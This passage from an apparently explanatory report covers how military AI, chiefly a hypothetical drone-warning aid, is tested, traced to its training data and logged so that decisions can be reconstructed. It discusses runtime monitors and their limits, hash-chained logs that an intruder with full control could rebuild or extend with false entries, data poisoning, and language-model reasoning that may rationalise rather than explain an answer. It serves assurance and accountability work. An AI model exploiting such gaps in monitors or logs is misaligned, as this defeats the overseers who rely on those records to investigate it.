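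The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but according to the paper, engineers have no convincing measure of similarity for software. This is a serious problem for learned components, because version 8 of the aid may share its code and most of its training images with version 7 but treat helicopters approaching head-on differently. A contractor who relies on version 7's record should at least compare the two versions on the same recordings and investigate every approach on which they disagree.

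Adding a second, independently built program is another way to get more confidence from limited tests. If two programs each failed once in 100 trials and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same trial only once in 10,000. But some inputs are hard for any program, so the programs tend to fail together more often than that. A second network would probably also do poorly on a distant helicopter seen head-on, especially if it was trained on the same images. A radar that measures rotor motion might help more than a second program that uses the same picture.

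### What simulation adds

Simulation can provide trials that a test range cannot. Engineers could run 100,000 virtual helicopter approaches in all kinds of weather without risking a pilot. The Department of Defense sees particular value in using simulation to find unusual failures and then running live tests to check whether the real system behaves the same way.

The most faithful simulation runs the system's actual software in real time on realistic sensor inputs, so the government needs rights to the software and people who can operate it. A simulated thermal image may look right to a person but lack a faint pattern the neural network relies on. Live data usually cover only a small part of the conditions engineers want to simulate, so it is difficult to check the simulation for the rest.

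Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment now matter more. Suppose experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator misrepresents helicopters in a way that hides the aid's errors. Running a million more simulated flights would not reduce that doubt, but comparing fifty real flights with simulations of the same flights might.

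### Limits on place, time and function

If a team cannot show that a system is reliable in all conditions, it can restrict the conditions in which the system works. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to constrain a system's behaviour, partly because this makes the risks easier to quantify. The aid might advise engagement only in good visibility and when no crewed aircraft is due. Testers would then have fewer conditions to cover, and their trials would resemble real use more closely.

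Limits also give the aid fewer chances to make a lethal mistake. If they cut the number of crewed aircraft it judges from ten a month to two, an aid that errs once in 1,000 approaches makes a mistake about every 42 years instead of every eight. In exchange, the base gets less help in bad weather and at busy times, and the enemy may learn to attack then. The limits also depend on a correct flight schedule, which will not include an aircraft that has strayed off course.

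### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system while it works. In what the Department of Defense calls runtime assurance, a learned model runs alongside a simpler, more dependable alternative, and a decision module chooses between them. The module might check whether the current input falls outside the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would alter the model's answer. If the answer failed such a check, the aid's module could display "unknown" and leave the decision to the crew.

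This is attractive because neither part has to be perfect. If the network mislabels one helicopter in 100 and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those errors, only one helicopter in 1,000 is mislabelled without the monitor catching it. The testers would need just 299 flights without an error to support the claim about the network. The claim about the monitor is harder to support, because they can test it only when the network is wrong.

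By the same formula, the monitor must catch 29 errors out of 29 to show that it misses fewer than 10 per cent. A network that errs once in 100 flights needs about 2,900 flights to produce that many errors, almost as many as a direct test of the complete system. A monitor can therefore make the aid safer, but it saves few of the flights needed to show this. Testers could create errors on purpose to save time, but the monitor might catch those more easily than natural ones.

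The Department of Defense also lists problems that the extra parts can create. The switch may come too late, the fallback may be unable to do the job, or the parts may interact unexpectedly. If the fallback is a person, testers have to consider attention, fatigue and response time, because handing a crew a difficult object with ten seconds left provides little protection.

### Comparison with the crew or system replaced

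Because people also make mistakes, British guidance expects AI to do at least as well as the people or method it replaces. The Ministry of Defence's version of this standard is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning at least as good overall. Teams may use this standard if the existing performance targets are still acceptable.

This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If crews with radar and binoculars mistake one crewed aircraft in 100 for a drone, the aid needs 299 error-free trials to show that it does better, instead of 2,995. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot may reduce the risk where human performance is known to be poor.

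The word "globally" still allows a reduction in one type of error to offset an increase in another. A team could claim an overall improvement if an aid caught 20 more drones a year but mislabeled one more helicopter, even though that mistake could endanger the people aboard. Comparing each type of error separately would reveal such trade-offs, so an official would have to accept or reject them openly.

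Because the aid gives advice, the comparison should also be between a crew that uses it and a crew that doesn't. A network that beats humans on recorded images may still make the crew perform worse if they stop looking out of the window.

The rarer the error, the longer the comparison takes. A conventional statistical test (5 per cent significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference) requires about 62 drones for each crew to distinguish one that misses 30 per cent of drones from one that misses 10 per cent. A base with 30 drones a month could collect that many by trying each arrangement for about two months. Distinguishing an error rate of two per 1,000 crewed aircraft from one per 1,000 would require about 23,500 aircraft for each arrangement, or nearly 200 years at ten aircraft a month.

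Advocates of fast fielding are right that use in the field can quickly show whether the aid catches more drones. But a single base would need a very long time to learn from field use whether the aid endangers pilots, which is the error advocates of prior proof most want evidence about.

### The proposal for AI readiness levels

The Pentagon rates the maturity of new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI prototype can reach level 7 by working in a realistic demonstration, then fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also does not explicitly account for data quality or how much people trust the system.

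They propose assessing AI against five criteria before deployment:

- Alignment: the system acts within its commanders' goals, orders and ethical limits. The aid must not advise shooting during a ceasefire.
- Justified confidence: test results support trust in the system, including under stress and with human operators.
- Governance: someone controls the versions, monitors the system and can switch it off.
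- Data readiness: the training and test data suit the mission. An aid trained only on summer images would score poorly for winter.
- Human readiness: the crew know how to use the system and when to doubt it.

A system would need an acceptable result on all five criteria to be fully ready. This improves on a single score, where a high average could hide a serious weakness. Under the proposal, a commander with an urgent need could still deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, if the shortfall is on record and the unit has a plan to manage it.

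The framework organises the evidence but does not make it easier to obtain. The paper acknowledges that justified confidence may require thousands of simulated sorties, and that deciding how much alignment is enough involves value judgements. Two assessors could still disagree about the aid unless someone first sets an error limit for helicopters. The criteria would be most useful as a list of reasons to stop, since a team with no winter images can discover the gap long before its first test flight.

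### Language models on staff tasks

Language models are harder to test because people use them for so many things. The Department of Defense describes generative AI testing as still in its infancy. Testers have to establish which tasks a model can do reliably, which may include tasks nobody trained it for, and how well it does each one. The Ministry of Defence warns that believable but wrong answers may lead operators into poor decisions.

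Browne and Bailey say their framework would hold back a model that invents information in 10 per cent of trials. They refer to tests in which a model invented information in only 0.1 per cent of cases when it first retrieved documents from a trusted source. A staff planning to rely on the lower figure would need 2,995 answers with no invented information to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate on its own work was below 0.1 per cent. The questions would have to resemble those officers ask, and ten rewordings of one question would not count as ten independent trials.

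If the staff used the model for 20 different tasks and wanted the same assurance for each, it would need 59,900 checked answers. At five minutes an answer, the checking would take about 5,000 hours, or a month's work for nearly 30 experts. That is a lot of work, but it could be done even within the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. A new model the next month would need the same checking again, so a sensible staff would concentrate on the few tasks where an invented fact could get someone killed.

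### The failure data that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree partly because hardly anyone can compare test predictions with later results. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers did not collect evidence of how often a property they had "proved" turned out to be false. For military AI, the equivalent would be to record, for every release, the error rates that its tests supported and the rates that units later observed.

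Such a record would need the number of objects of each type as well as the number of mistakes, because one misidentified helicopter among 50 is a much higher error rate than one among 50,000. It would also need near misses, the true identity of each object, the model version, the conditions and the crew's decision.

If releases with strong test results rarely exceeded their promised error rates in service, the case for requiring proof of reliability before fielding would be much stronger. If most serious errors came from conditions that testers could not reasonably have included, long tests would look like a poor use of time, and money would be better spent on monitoring and quick repairs. Tests could well predict some types of error, such as mistakes about helicopters, much better than others, such as mistakes about enemy drones.

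Forces could collect much of this through silent trials like the one suggested earlier, before the aid advises anyone. If 50 bases ran the same version and each saw ten crewed aircraft a month, they would record 3,000 approaches in six months. That is just enough to support a claim of fewer than one mistake in 1,000, provided the aid makes none and the 50 bases are typical of where it will be used. The version would also have to stay unchanged for those six months. If a contractor retrained the model every month to keep up with repainted drones, each version would have only about 500 approaches, enough to show a mistake rate below about one in 167.

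## Whether a trained model can be traced to its requirements and data

When a contractor retrains the drone-warning aid every month, no version is in use long enough for test counts alone to support a strict error limit. The contractor could try to supplement them with evidence of how it built the aid. If every requirement is linked to a design decision, and every decision to a test, a reviewer can look for omissions before anything goes wrong. This works well for conventional software, but with a learned component some of these links are missing, and the records that replace them support weaker conclusions.

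### The chain in conventional software

The Ministry of Defence describes the traditional chain as a series of levels. A system-level requirement states what the whole system must achieve. High-level software requirements state what the software must do to help achieve it, and low-level requirements state how the software will do this. Programmers write code to meet the low-level requirements, testers check the code, and engineers keep links between the levels in both directions.

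Part of the aid could work this way. Suppose it must never advise shooting at an object that broadcasts a civil aircraft's identification signal:

- System level: the aid gives no advice to engage an object that sends a valid civil signal.
- High level: the software compares each radar track with the signals that the receiver has picked up, and displays "crewed aircraft" when they match.
- Low level: a signal matches a track if it reports a position within 300 metres of the track and arrived in the past five seconds.
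- Code and test: one function makes the comparison, and testers try it at 299 and 301 metres.

A reviewer can follow the links from requirements down to code and tests to find any requirement that was not implemented or tested. Following the links back up shows why each piece of code exists. A function that serves no requirement may be left over from another product and could do something nobody wanted.

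An expert can catch mistakes in the low-level requirements by reading them. For example, an expert can see without a test flight that the 300-metre rule could fail to match a fast jet with its own signal, because the jet covers more than a kilometre in five seconds.

### Where learning breaks the chain

The aid also has to recognise helicopters that transmit nothing. Engineers can write a high-level requirement for this, such as recognising a helicopter from any angle at up to five kilometres, but not a low-level one, because nobody can specify what every helicopter looks like.

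According to the Ministry of Defence, engineers who use machine learning often lose traceability in both directions at this low level. No single number in the trained model corresponds to a particular requirement, so a reviewer can't find an explicit rule, such as the 300-metre rule, to challenge.

The ministry therefore says that where engineers can break a requirement down into low-level ones, they should document and trace it as they would for ordinary software. If the behaviour is learned instead, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the "intent" of the high-level requirement. For major and higher-risk systems, the ministry also sees a need for a recorded, agreed argument for using AI instead of another approach. The aid's team might have to explain why ordinary rules applied to radar measurements of rotor motion would not be good enough.

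### Data requirements

A data requirement partly replaces the missing low-level requirement. It describes the data the model must learn from, which the ministry wants to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

Balancing the training data is hard when some cases are rare. If the contractor records 9,000 approaches at a base where ten objects in 1,000 are crewed aircraft, about 90 of the recordings will show crewed aircraft. If a third of those are helicopters and a sixth of the helicopters approach head-on, the data will contain only five examples of the view the network is most likely to misclassify. The ministry accepts that rare classes may need to appear more often in the data than in life, so the contractor could add 1,200 head-on recordings. But training on so many helicopters may bias the network towards that class, so that it labels more drones as crewed aircraft. The proportion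 is a design decision that a reviewer can challenge, much as the expert challenged the 300 metres.

### One requirement, traced

With good records, the chain for the aid's most important requirement might look like this:

| Link | Record |
| --- | --- |
| System requirement | Label fewer than one crewed aircraft in 1,000 as a drone |
| High-level requirement | Recognise helicopters from any angle, by day, dusk and night, at up to five kilometres |
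| Data requirement | At least 1,200 recordings of helicopters seen head-on, a third of them at dusk, from four or more sites |
| Provenance | For each recording: the place, time and sensor, who labelled it and who checked the label |
| Training run | Data set version 12, the training code, every setting and the model that training started from |
| Model | Version 8, with a digital fingerprint of its file |
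| Test | 2,995 separate approaches by crewed aircraft, with no mistakes |
| Release | The official who approved version 8, its operational design domain and the bases that received it |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single number in the model almost certainly changes the code, so a base can confirm that it is running the version that passed the tests. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to control versions of all data that influences the AI's output, including descriptive data, as strictly as versions of the AI itself.

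These links help when somebody finds a mistake. Suppose one labeller confused gulls with small drones for two weeks. The contractor can look up which data sets contain that person's labels, which models were trained on those sets and which bases have those models. Without these records, it would have to retest every version or withdraw them all.

The chain proves much less about the trained weights, the numbers inside the model. Suppose the contractor makes its dusk recordings at four airfields, because helicopters are easy to film there. Runway lights appear in nearly all of the recordings, and the network learns to associate them with crewed aircraft. Every entry in the table is accurate, and the recordings meet the data requirement. If the test recordings also come from airfields, version 8 passes. When a helicopter later approaches head-on over the sea, with no lights below it, the aid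 labels it a drone.

The trained model also depends on chance, because training usually starts from random numbers or at least shuffles the examples at random. Two runs on the same data can produce networks that score equally well but give different results for rare objects. The first five rows of the table would be the same for both runs unless the contractor also recorded the random choices.

The contractor can test whether the head-on recordings affected the network by retraining it without them. If mistakes about helicopters rise sharply, the recordings mattered. The test doesn't show what the network learned from them, and each such test requires another training run.

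### Model cards and bills of materials

The table describes what the contractor knows, but the people who receive the model need a shorter version, which a model card can provide. The Ministry of Defence requires every model built for real use to come with a statement of its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses, and it circulated a template model card internally. Before a team reuses or retrains an existing model, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied that they have access to this information. If the card for version 8 listed "dusk recordings from airfields only", staff at a coastal base would have a reason to hesitate before using the model.

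A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, including those from other companies. A bill of materials for AI adds the data sets, the training settings and any model the developers started from. If researchers discover a flaw in a widely used image model, a buyer can search its bills of materials to find which of its systems were built on that model.

Such a list shows what went into the model but not what the model learned from it. It can also omit the origins of the items it lists. If the aid's network began as a public image model, the bill may give only that model's name, version and fingerprint, and the millions of pictures used to train it may have no recorded history.

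### The acquisition study

American policy requires less of this traceability than a buyer might expect. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, a June 2026 study by Daniel Lugo and James Davis of Purdue University, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The study used Policy Scenario Analysis, which applies the real rules to an imaginary program to find where they stop helping.

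The main scenario, "Targeting AI", has a lot in common with the drone-warning aid. It combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and it has to run near the front with poor communications. For comparison, Lugo and Davis put a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. As mentioned earlier, they rated the coverage of testing as explicit. They rated the guidance on data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight as partial.

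The rating for cybersecurity and traceability covers strong requirements for cybersecurity and weak ones for traceability. Programs must assess their supply chain and development tools repeatedly, and program managers are responsible for cybersecurity. But Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement that each release have a record linking its data versions, training settings, weights, software dependencies and fielded configuration. Without such a record, the team might be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from an attack on the code, poisoned data, a tampered model or an untrustworthy outside component. It might also be unable to return to a version it knew to be good. Ordinary version control was generally enough for the flight planner, which had no trained model.

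Programs must protect sensitive data from theft and plan for the rights to use it, but no rule sets minimum requirements for provenance, label quality or data set versions. Lugo and Davis recommend a data annex for AI programs and a mandatory provenance chain.

One of the two researchers made the coding judgements alone because he had the defence purchasing experience, so another rater might distinguish "partial" from "explicit" differently. The finding about release records depends less on his judgement, since anyone can check it against the documents. The study covers only the planning phase and policies in force by November 2025. It can't show how many real programs lack these records, because a careful team might keep them without being told to.

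### The 2026 software instruction

The Pentagon has since issued a rule that seems to fill the gap. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. The rule requires software teams to record the models, versions and "significant datasets used to generate or test software". The record goes into an evidence package with the software bill of materials, to help people trace "AI-driven components".

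The sentence appears in a part of the instruction about using AI to develop software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, also presents the requirements as applying to that use. If the aid's contractor used a coding assistant to write the program that draws labels on the crew's screen, it would have to record which assistant and version it used, and any significant data set it used to test that program. Those records would be useful if the assistant were later found to insert a particular bug, but they would contain no information about the pictures used to train the aid's network to recognise helicopters.

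One could argue for a broader reading, in which a trained network is software "generated" by its training data. The phrase "AI-driven components" gives that reading some support. The glossary gives it less, since it defines software mainly as programs made up of instructions, which is a poor description of millions of learned numbers. The glossary also doesn't define "significant".

In the same instruction, the Department of War also requires a verifiable history of how each piece of software was built and a chain of custody for its components. If officials treated training as part of the build, these requirements would cover much of the table above. The chief information officer sets the formats for that evidence and could make clear that training is covered by adding training data and settings to those formats. Until then, a contractor could probably comply without recording how it trained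 the fielded model.

The instruction also exempts software funded as research or prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. That may be too late to preserve training records, since the contractor could have trained the aid's first network as a prototype and then overwritten the data. Parts of the department can also apply for exceptions.

### Purchased models and what suppliers withhold

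A trained model is harder to trace to its requirements and data when another company owns most of the links between them. A supplier may refuse to hand over training data because it is valuable to competitors, or because the supplier licensed it from someone who forbids sharing. Other suppliers never had the data because they built on somebody else's model.

The British Ministry of Defence wants the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI built for the ministry. Teams must record the provenance of their data, including third-party data. They must also require suppliers that use outside software to make a convincing case that it does not undermine confidence in the result. But the ministry's directive says only that contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms, so a team could sign a contract that gives it no way to check the provenance it must record.

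Besides making the supplier keep its training data and report every model change, a useful contract for the aid would give the ministry these rights:

- to inspect the training data and labelling records, at the supplier's offices if necessary
- to use the data to retrain the model, with another company if the first one fails
- to test each version on recordings that the supplier has never seen

The right to retrain the model often costs the most, since it lets the buyer leave the supplier. A right to inspect is enough for an audit and may be easier to negotiate.

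The Department of War wants software licences to address "audit rights" alongside usage metrics, but in commercial licensing the phrase often refers to the vendor's right to check how many copies the customer is running. The department also requires that its developers' AI tools allow auditing of how they are used, which is different from auditing how they were trained.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said it was difficult to establish who owned the data and intellectual property. Some of the more experienced officials said the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms.

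Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven, a program that uses AI to analyse imagery, without well-defined or documented requirements, in order to get new capabilities quickly. They then found that they couldn't hold vendors to account for what they delivered. Even complete data records would not have helped much, because there were no clear, documented requirements to trace them to. The program has been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. It also held a two-day meeting on data rights, after which officials still wanted more training on the contract clauses.

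Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a civilian agency, used an existing contract for an AI planning tool because a new one would have taken too long. That contract did not let them require the vendor to run tests after the award. Under government-wide guidance from April 2025, buyers should keep their own test data where the vendor cannot access it, but the contract must also provide for the testing.

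GAO also found that agencies often buy AI as a service. The buyer may then have no model file to fingerprint and have to trust the vendor about which version produced a given output.

The 13 cases don't represent all government purchases, and the findings rest largely on what officials said. But they are consistent with an earlier GAO review of selected Pentagon programs, which found that none of the completed intellectual property strategies contained everything that policy required. Shortfalls in data rights had left programs dependent on a single supplier. Staff also struggled to check the thousands of data products that did arrive, so a ministry that obtains the right to see 9,000 labelled recordings will also need staff to review them.

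### Whether tests can replace the trail

If suppliers won't share their records, buyers may decide to rely on tests alone. Advocates of this approach argue that a helicopter crew cares how its AI aid behaves and gains nothing from extensive documentation of a bad model. Armed forces already trust pilots because of exams and check flights, without any record of what happened in their brains while they learned.

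This argument is right that the low-level link is missing. No data record shows how the network recognises a helicopter, so tests are the best available evidence that it does. The comparison with pilots is limited, though, because examiners have long experience of how people go wrong, and a pilot who can land at three airports can nearly always land at a fourth.

The argument fails for provenance and version control, because the tests depend on them. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,995 test approaches were also in the training data, perhaps because two teams copied recordings from the same archive. The network may have memorised those answers, which leaves 1,495 fair trials. If it makes no mistakes, those trials rule out an error rate above about one in 500, instead of one in 1,000. The test score would be the same, and a buyer who cannot see the training data or a record of its contents has little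 chance of noticing the overlap.

Provenance also helps testers decide what to test. A tester who sees that every dusk recording came from an airfield will think of flying a helicopter in over the sea at dusk. Without that information, a tester might try this only by luck or after many flights. Faults that an enemy plants in the data are even harder to find by testing, because they may appear only when the enemy chooses.

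Advocates of fast fielding needn't object to most of these requirements, because training software can automatically save the data version, settings and fingerprint on each run, at little cost and without delay. A base that urgently needs version 9 could have it tonight, after the tests, and reviewers could examine the records the following week. If the records aren't saved during training, it may be impossible to reconstruct them a year later.

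A buyer who can't get the records still has choices. Tests and a promise to announce new versions may be enough for an AI tool that sorts spare parts. For the aid, the buyer could use the purchased model only to detect that something is approaching, and use a component with a known history to distinguish drones from crewed aircraft.

Estimates of how much tracing adds to good testing rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Neither the ministry's directive nor the Purdue study gives figures on how many faults the records reveal that tests miss. A laboratory could measure this by building 20 versions of the aid with planted faults, such as missing dusk recordings, swapped labels or test data copied into the training set. It would give one team only the models and another team the models with their records, then compare what each found in a month. If the team without records found nearly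 all the faults, buyers could stop paying for much of the record-keeping.

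## Whether logs can reconstruct a decision

The contractor's training records end when a model goes into service. They can't show what happened in the earlier example, when the drone-warning aid labelled a light aircraft as a drone with a score of 0.91 and the crew shot it down at 4.12 that night. For that, investigators need decision traceability, and they would have three questions:

- What happened? They need the order of events, from the first radar return to the shot.
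- Would the aid do it again? They need to run the same model on the same inputs.
- Why did it happen? They need to find out which inputs, settings or human choices made the difference.

A few lines of text may answer the first question. Answering the second also requires the sensor data, and even a complete recording answers only part of the third.

### What the log must hold

For the 4.12 shooting, a useful log would contain at least these entries:

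| Entry | In the example | What investigators lose without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor inputs | Radar track, both camera feeds, radio signals | Any means of checking the label or rerunning the model |
| Synchronised times | One clock for every device | The order of events |
| Model version | Version 8 and its fingerprint | Certainty that they are testing the right model |
| Settings | Advise engagement above 0.90 | Whether the advice followed the design |
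| Output and confidence | "Drone", 0.91, with the scores for the other labels | How close the decision was |
| The crew's screen | What appeared, and when | Whether the crew saw the output in time |
| The crew's actions | Button presses, spoken orders, calls to air traffic control | Whether anyone checked the label |
| Orders in force | Alert level, rules on opening fire, flights due | Whether the crew had permission to fire |

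If a log omits even one setting, an investigator can be unable to tell whether the system worked as intended or had a software fault. For example, a score of 0.91 should produce advice to engage if the threshold is 0.90, but not if it is 0.95.

Synchronized clocks matter just as much. Suppose the aid's log shows that it corrected its label to "crewed aircraft" at 04:12:29, and the voice recorder shows that the commander ordered the shot at 04:12:31. Going by those times, she ignored the correction. But if the recorder's clock was three seconds fast, she gave the order at 04:12:28, before the correction appeared.

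*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses hypothetical cases from a bank and a hospital to show what information investigators need, including the live model version, its settings and the approvals behind it. According to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads in many organisations.

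Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, looked at more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. He found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, the links to other systems and the information needed for oversight, such as human overrides. He was proposing his own format, so he had a reason to look for gaps. One of the formats, from a battle management system, links each message to the earlier messages it drew on. It works only if every algorithm uses the same message system, a serious restriction for a base whose radar, cameras and radio receiver come from three suppliers.

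### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these accounts with data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes showed that the airliner had climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it, and had been sending a civilian identification code. Without the tapes, the sincere but mistaken accounts of several witnesses would have supported the claim that the aircraft was diving to attack.

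The tapes showed what the aircraft did but not why trained operators misread its altitude. Fogarty's team inferred from interviews that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a part. The ship's displays probably contributed, since operators had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. This is a good reason to record the crew's screen as well as the data behind it, because a crew can believe the opposite of what accurate radar data show.

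### How much to store

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second at 2 MB each produces 60 MB a second, or 72 GB in 20 minutes. A log of tracks, the system's running estimates of each object's location and identity, is much smaller. If the aid follows 200 tracks and updates each one ten times a second at 1 kB an update, it produces 2 MB a second, or 2.4 GB in 20 minutes. Over a full day, the video from one camera comes to about 5.2 TB and the tracks to about 173 GB.

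The smaller log shows where each object went, which label the aid gave it and when the label changed. It doesn't contain the picture, so nobody can look for a propeller and a cockpit or rerun the image network. It also omits anything the system never detected. If the aid failed to create a track for an approaching drone, the log will contain nothing at that place and time, just as it would if the sky had been empty.

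Compressing video saves space, but the usual methods discard fine detail that people don't notice. The network may depend on that detail, so rerunning it on the compressed video could produce a different label.

A sensible compromise is to keep all the video for a day and permanently save the 20 minutes around every alarm. The busier base would have about 40 alarms a month, 30 from drones and ten from birds, so it would save roughly 2.9 TB a month for each camera. But if the aid labels a helicopter as a bird, no alarm sounds and the video is deleted after a day. The base should also save some periods at random, so that engineers have a chance of finding mistakes that nobody noticed.

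### Hash chains

People who might face blame could want to change the log. A hash chain makes later changes visible. It uses the short fingerprints described earlier, which engineers call hashes:

1. The aid writes the first entry and calculates a hash from it.
2. It writes the second entry, attaches the first hash and calculates a new hash from the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
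4. Once a minute, it sends the latest hash to a headquarters that the base does not control.

If someone changes the score from 0.91 to 0.61 the next morning, the hash for that entry no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The person could recalculate all of them, since the method is not secret, but the result would differ from the copies at headquarters. The fourth step is essential because, if the base holds the only copy of the chain, anyone with full control of the computer can rebuild it without leaving a trace.

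The hash chain protects only the entries already in it. An intruder who takes over the computer at 4.10 can write false entries from then on, and the chain will preserve them. Solozobov notes the same limit in a well-known secure logging design by Schneier and Kelsey. That design exposes changes to entries written before a break-in but can't prevent deletions or false additions afterward. A hash chain also can't correct the data from a badly aimed camera or a radar that an enemy has deceived.

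A log cannot record an input that the system never received. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The US Army's investigation found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). About 20 minutes before the strike, a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear. Even an unaltered log from that radar would have contained no trace of the drone, so investigators would have needed other evidence to learn that it was there.

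### Replay

Replay means running the recorded inputs through the same model version to see whether it gives the same output. Investigators load version 8, confirm its fingerprint, restore the settings from that night and feed in the saved radar, camera and radio data. If the aid again displays "drone" with a score of 0.91, the recording probably contains everything the label depended on, and version 8 would make the same mistake if the same data arrived again.

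Identical inputs can still give different outputs. Some systems make random choices while they run, as most language models do when they pick each word. Others depend on earlier inputs. The aid tracks objects over time, so a replay that starts at 4.11 may differ from the original run, which had been tracking objects in the sky since midnight.

Hardware can also make a model answer the same prompt differently. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. They gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token (a word or piece of a word). This happened because the server was processing requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changed the arithmetic. With software that removed this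 effect, all 1,000 answers matched. A different graphics processor or software version can still change the result, so the log has to identify both.

Investigators should therefore run the unchanged recording many times before they test anything else. If the score varies between 0.88 and 0.93, they cannot attribute a fall to 0.90 to a change in the inputs. That spread would also be an important finding, because the aid, set to advise engagement above 0.90, would sometimes have advised holding fire against the same aircraft.

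### Changing one input at a time

To find out why the aid made its mistake, investigators can change one input and keep the rest the same. They might replace the thermal image with one of the same aircraft from another angle and find that the score stays near 0.91. If they then replace the radar's speed reading with a typical one for a light aircraft, and the score falls to 0.35, the speed reading affected the score.

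The replacement has to be plausible. A completely black image is unlike anything in the training data, so the aid's response to it is weak evidence of how it uses ordinary images. For a similar reason, Mahale generates an alternative result for a step in an AI agent's work instead of removing the step.

Changing one input at a time can also miss redundant causes. If the speed reading and the thermal image are each enough to produce the label "drone", changing either one alone leaves the score high, so neither appears to matter. Investigators can test combinations of inputs, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 15 for four inputs to more than a million for 20.

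A clear result can show that version 8 relied on the speed reading, but investigators need the training records to learn why it came to do so.

### AI agents and the September 2026 proposal

An AI agent is harder to investigate because each step can change the steps after it. Mahale, in a draft dated 9 September 2026, asks what a log must contain before anyone can work out which step caused the outcome. He uses an abstract chain of four steps, which could describe an agent that scores threats for the base:

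- It records the weather, which has no effect on the score.
- It looks up whether a flight is due. In this simplified example, the answer is "no flight" half the time.
- It formats a message, which also has no effect.
- It classifies the object. The result agrees with the lookup nine times out of ten and contradicts it otherwise.

The lookup and the classification each supply half of the final score. On the night in question, both indicated a drone, so the score was 1.

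Investigators could rerun one step and every step after it. Rerunning the lookup gives an average score of 0.5. Rerunning the weather note also gives an average of 0.5, because the lookup comes later and may return a different answer when it runs again. The test therefore gives the same result for the weather note, which did nothing, as for the lookup, which mattered most.

Mahale's remedy is to record the random choices and reuse them for the later steps. Rerunning the weather note then leaves the score at 1, while rerunning the lookup still lowers it to an average of 0.5. This works unless the classification contradicted the lookup, as it does in one run in ten. In those runs the two halves of the score cancel out, so the score is 0.5 whatever the lookup returns. The test then shows no effect even though the lookup supplies half of the score, so a result of zero doesn't prove that a step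 played no part in the decision.

From this, Mahale derives 12 requirements for a log. Several go beyond what the aid would need:

- which earlier output each step used
- the source of every random choice
- how likely the model considered each option when it chose
- the state of any outside data at the moment the agent read it
- a label on every tool that says whether using it again would have real effects

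It must be possible to replay a weapon's decision without firing the gun. Recording the source of random choices takes almost no effort if designers plan for it, but they cannot add it afterwards. Recording the likelihood of each option is the most demanding requirement. Mahale accepts that developers may drop it, though the results are then less precise.

The proposal is untested in practice. Mahale checked the mathematics on small artificial chains, but published the plan for his main experiment without running it because he had no live system to use. The experiment would compare the steps that monitoring tools tend to highlight, such as the longest or the last, with the steps that caused the outcome. He wrote with civilian systems in mind, and no developer has tried to meet his requirements. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing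 the risks of AI agents, but find that some of the practices behind these principles are much more mature than others.

### A model's own explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They produce this text in the same way as the rest of their output, by choosing likely words, so a log of it does not necessarily record what determined the answer. A model can write a sensible justification for an answer that depended on the order of the options in the question.

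*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that people can test from accounts that merely rationalise an outcome. Suppose an agent writes, "No flight is due, so this is probably a drone." Investigators can change the schedule so that a flight is due and rerun the agent many times. If it answers "drone" just as often, the missing flight was probably not the deciding factor. If the answers change, the explanation has passed one test, though other factors may also have mattered.

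The text still belongs in the log because it can suggest what to test and, if the crew read it during the incident, it is part of what influenced them. Investigators should treat it as testimony to check against the data, much as Fogarty's team treated the accounts of the Vincennes crew.

### Records in war

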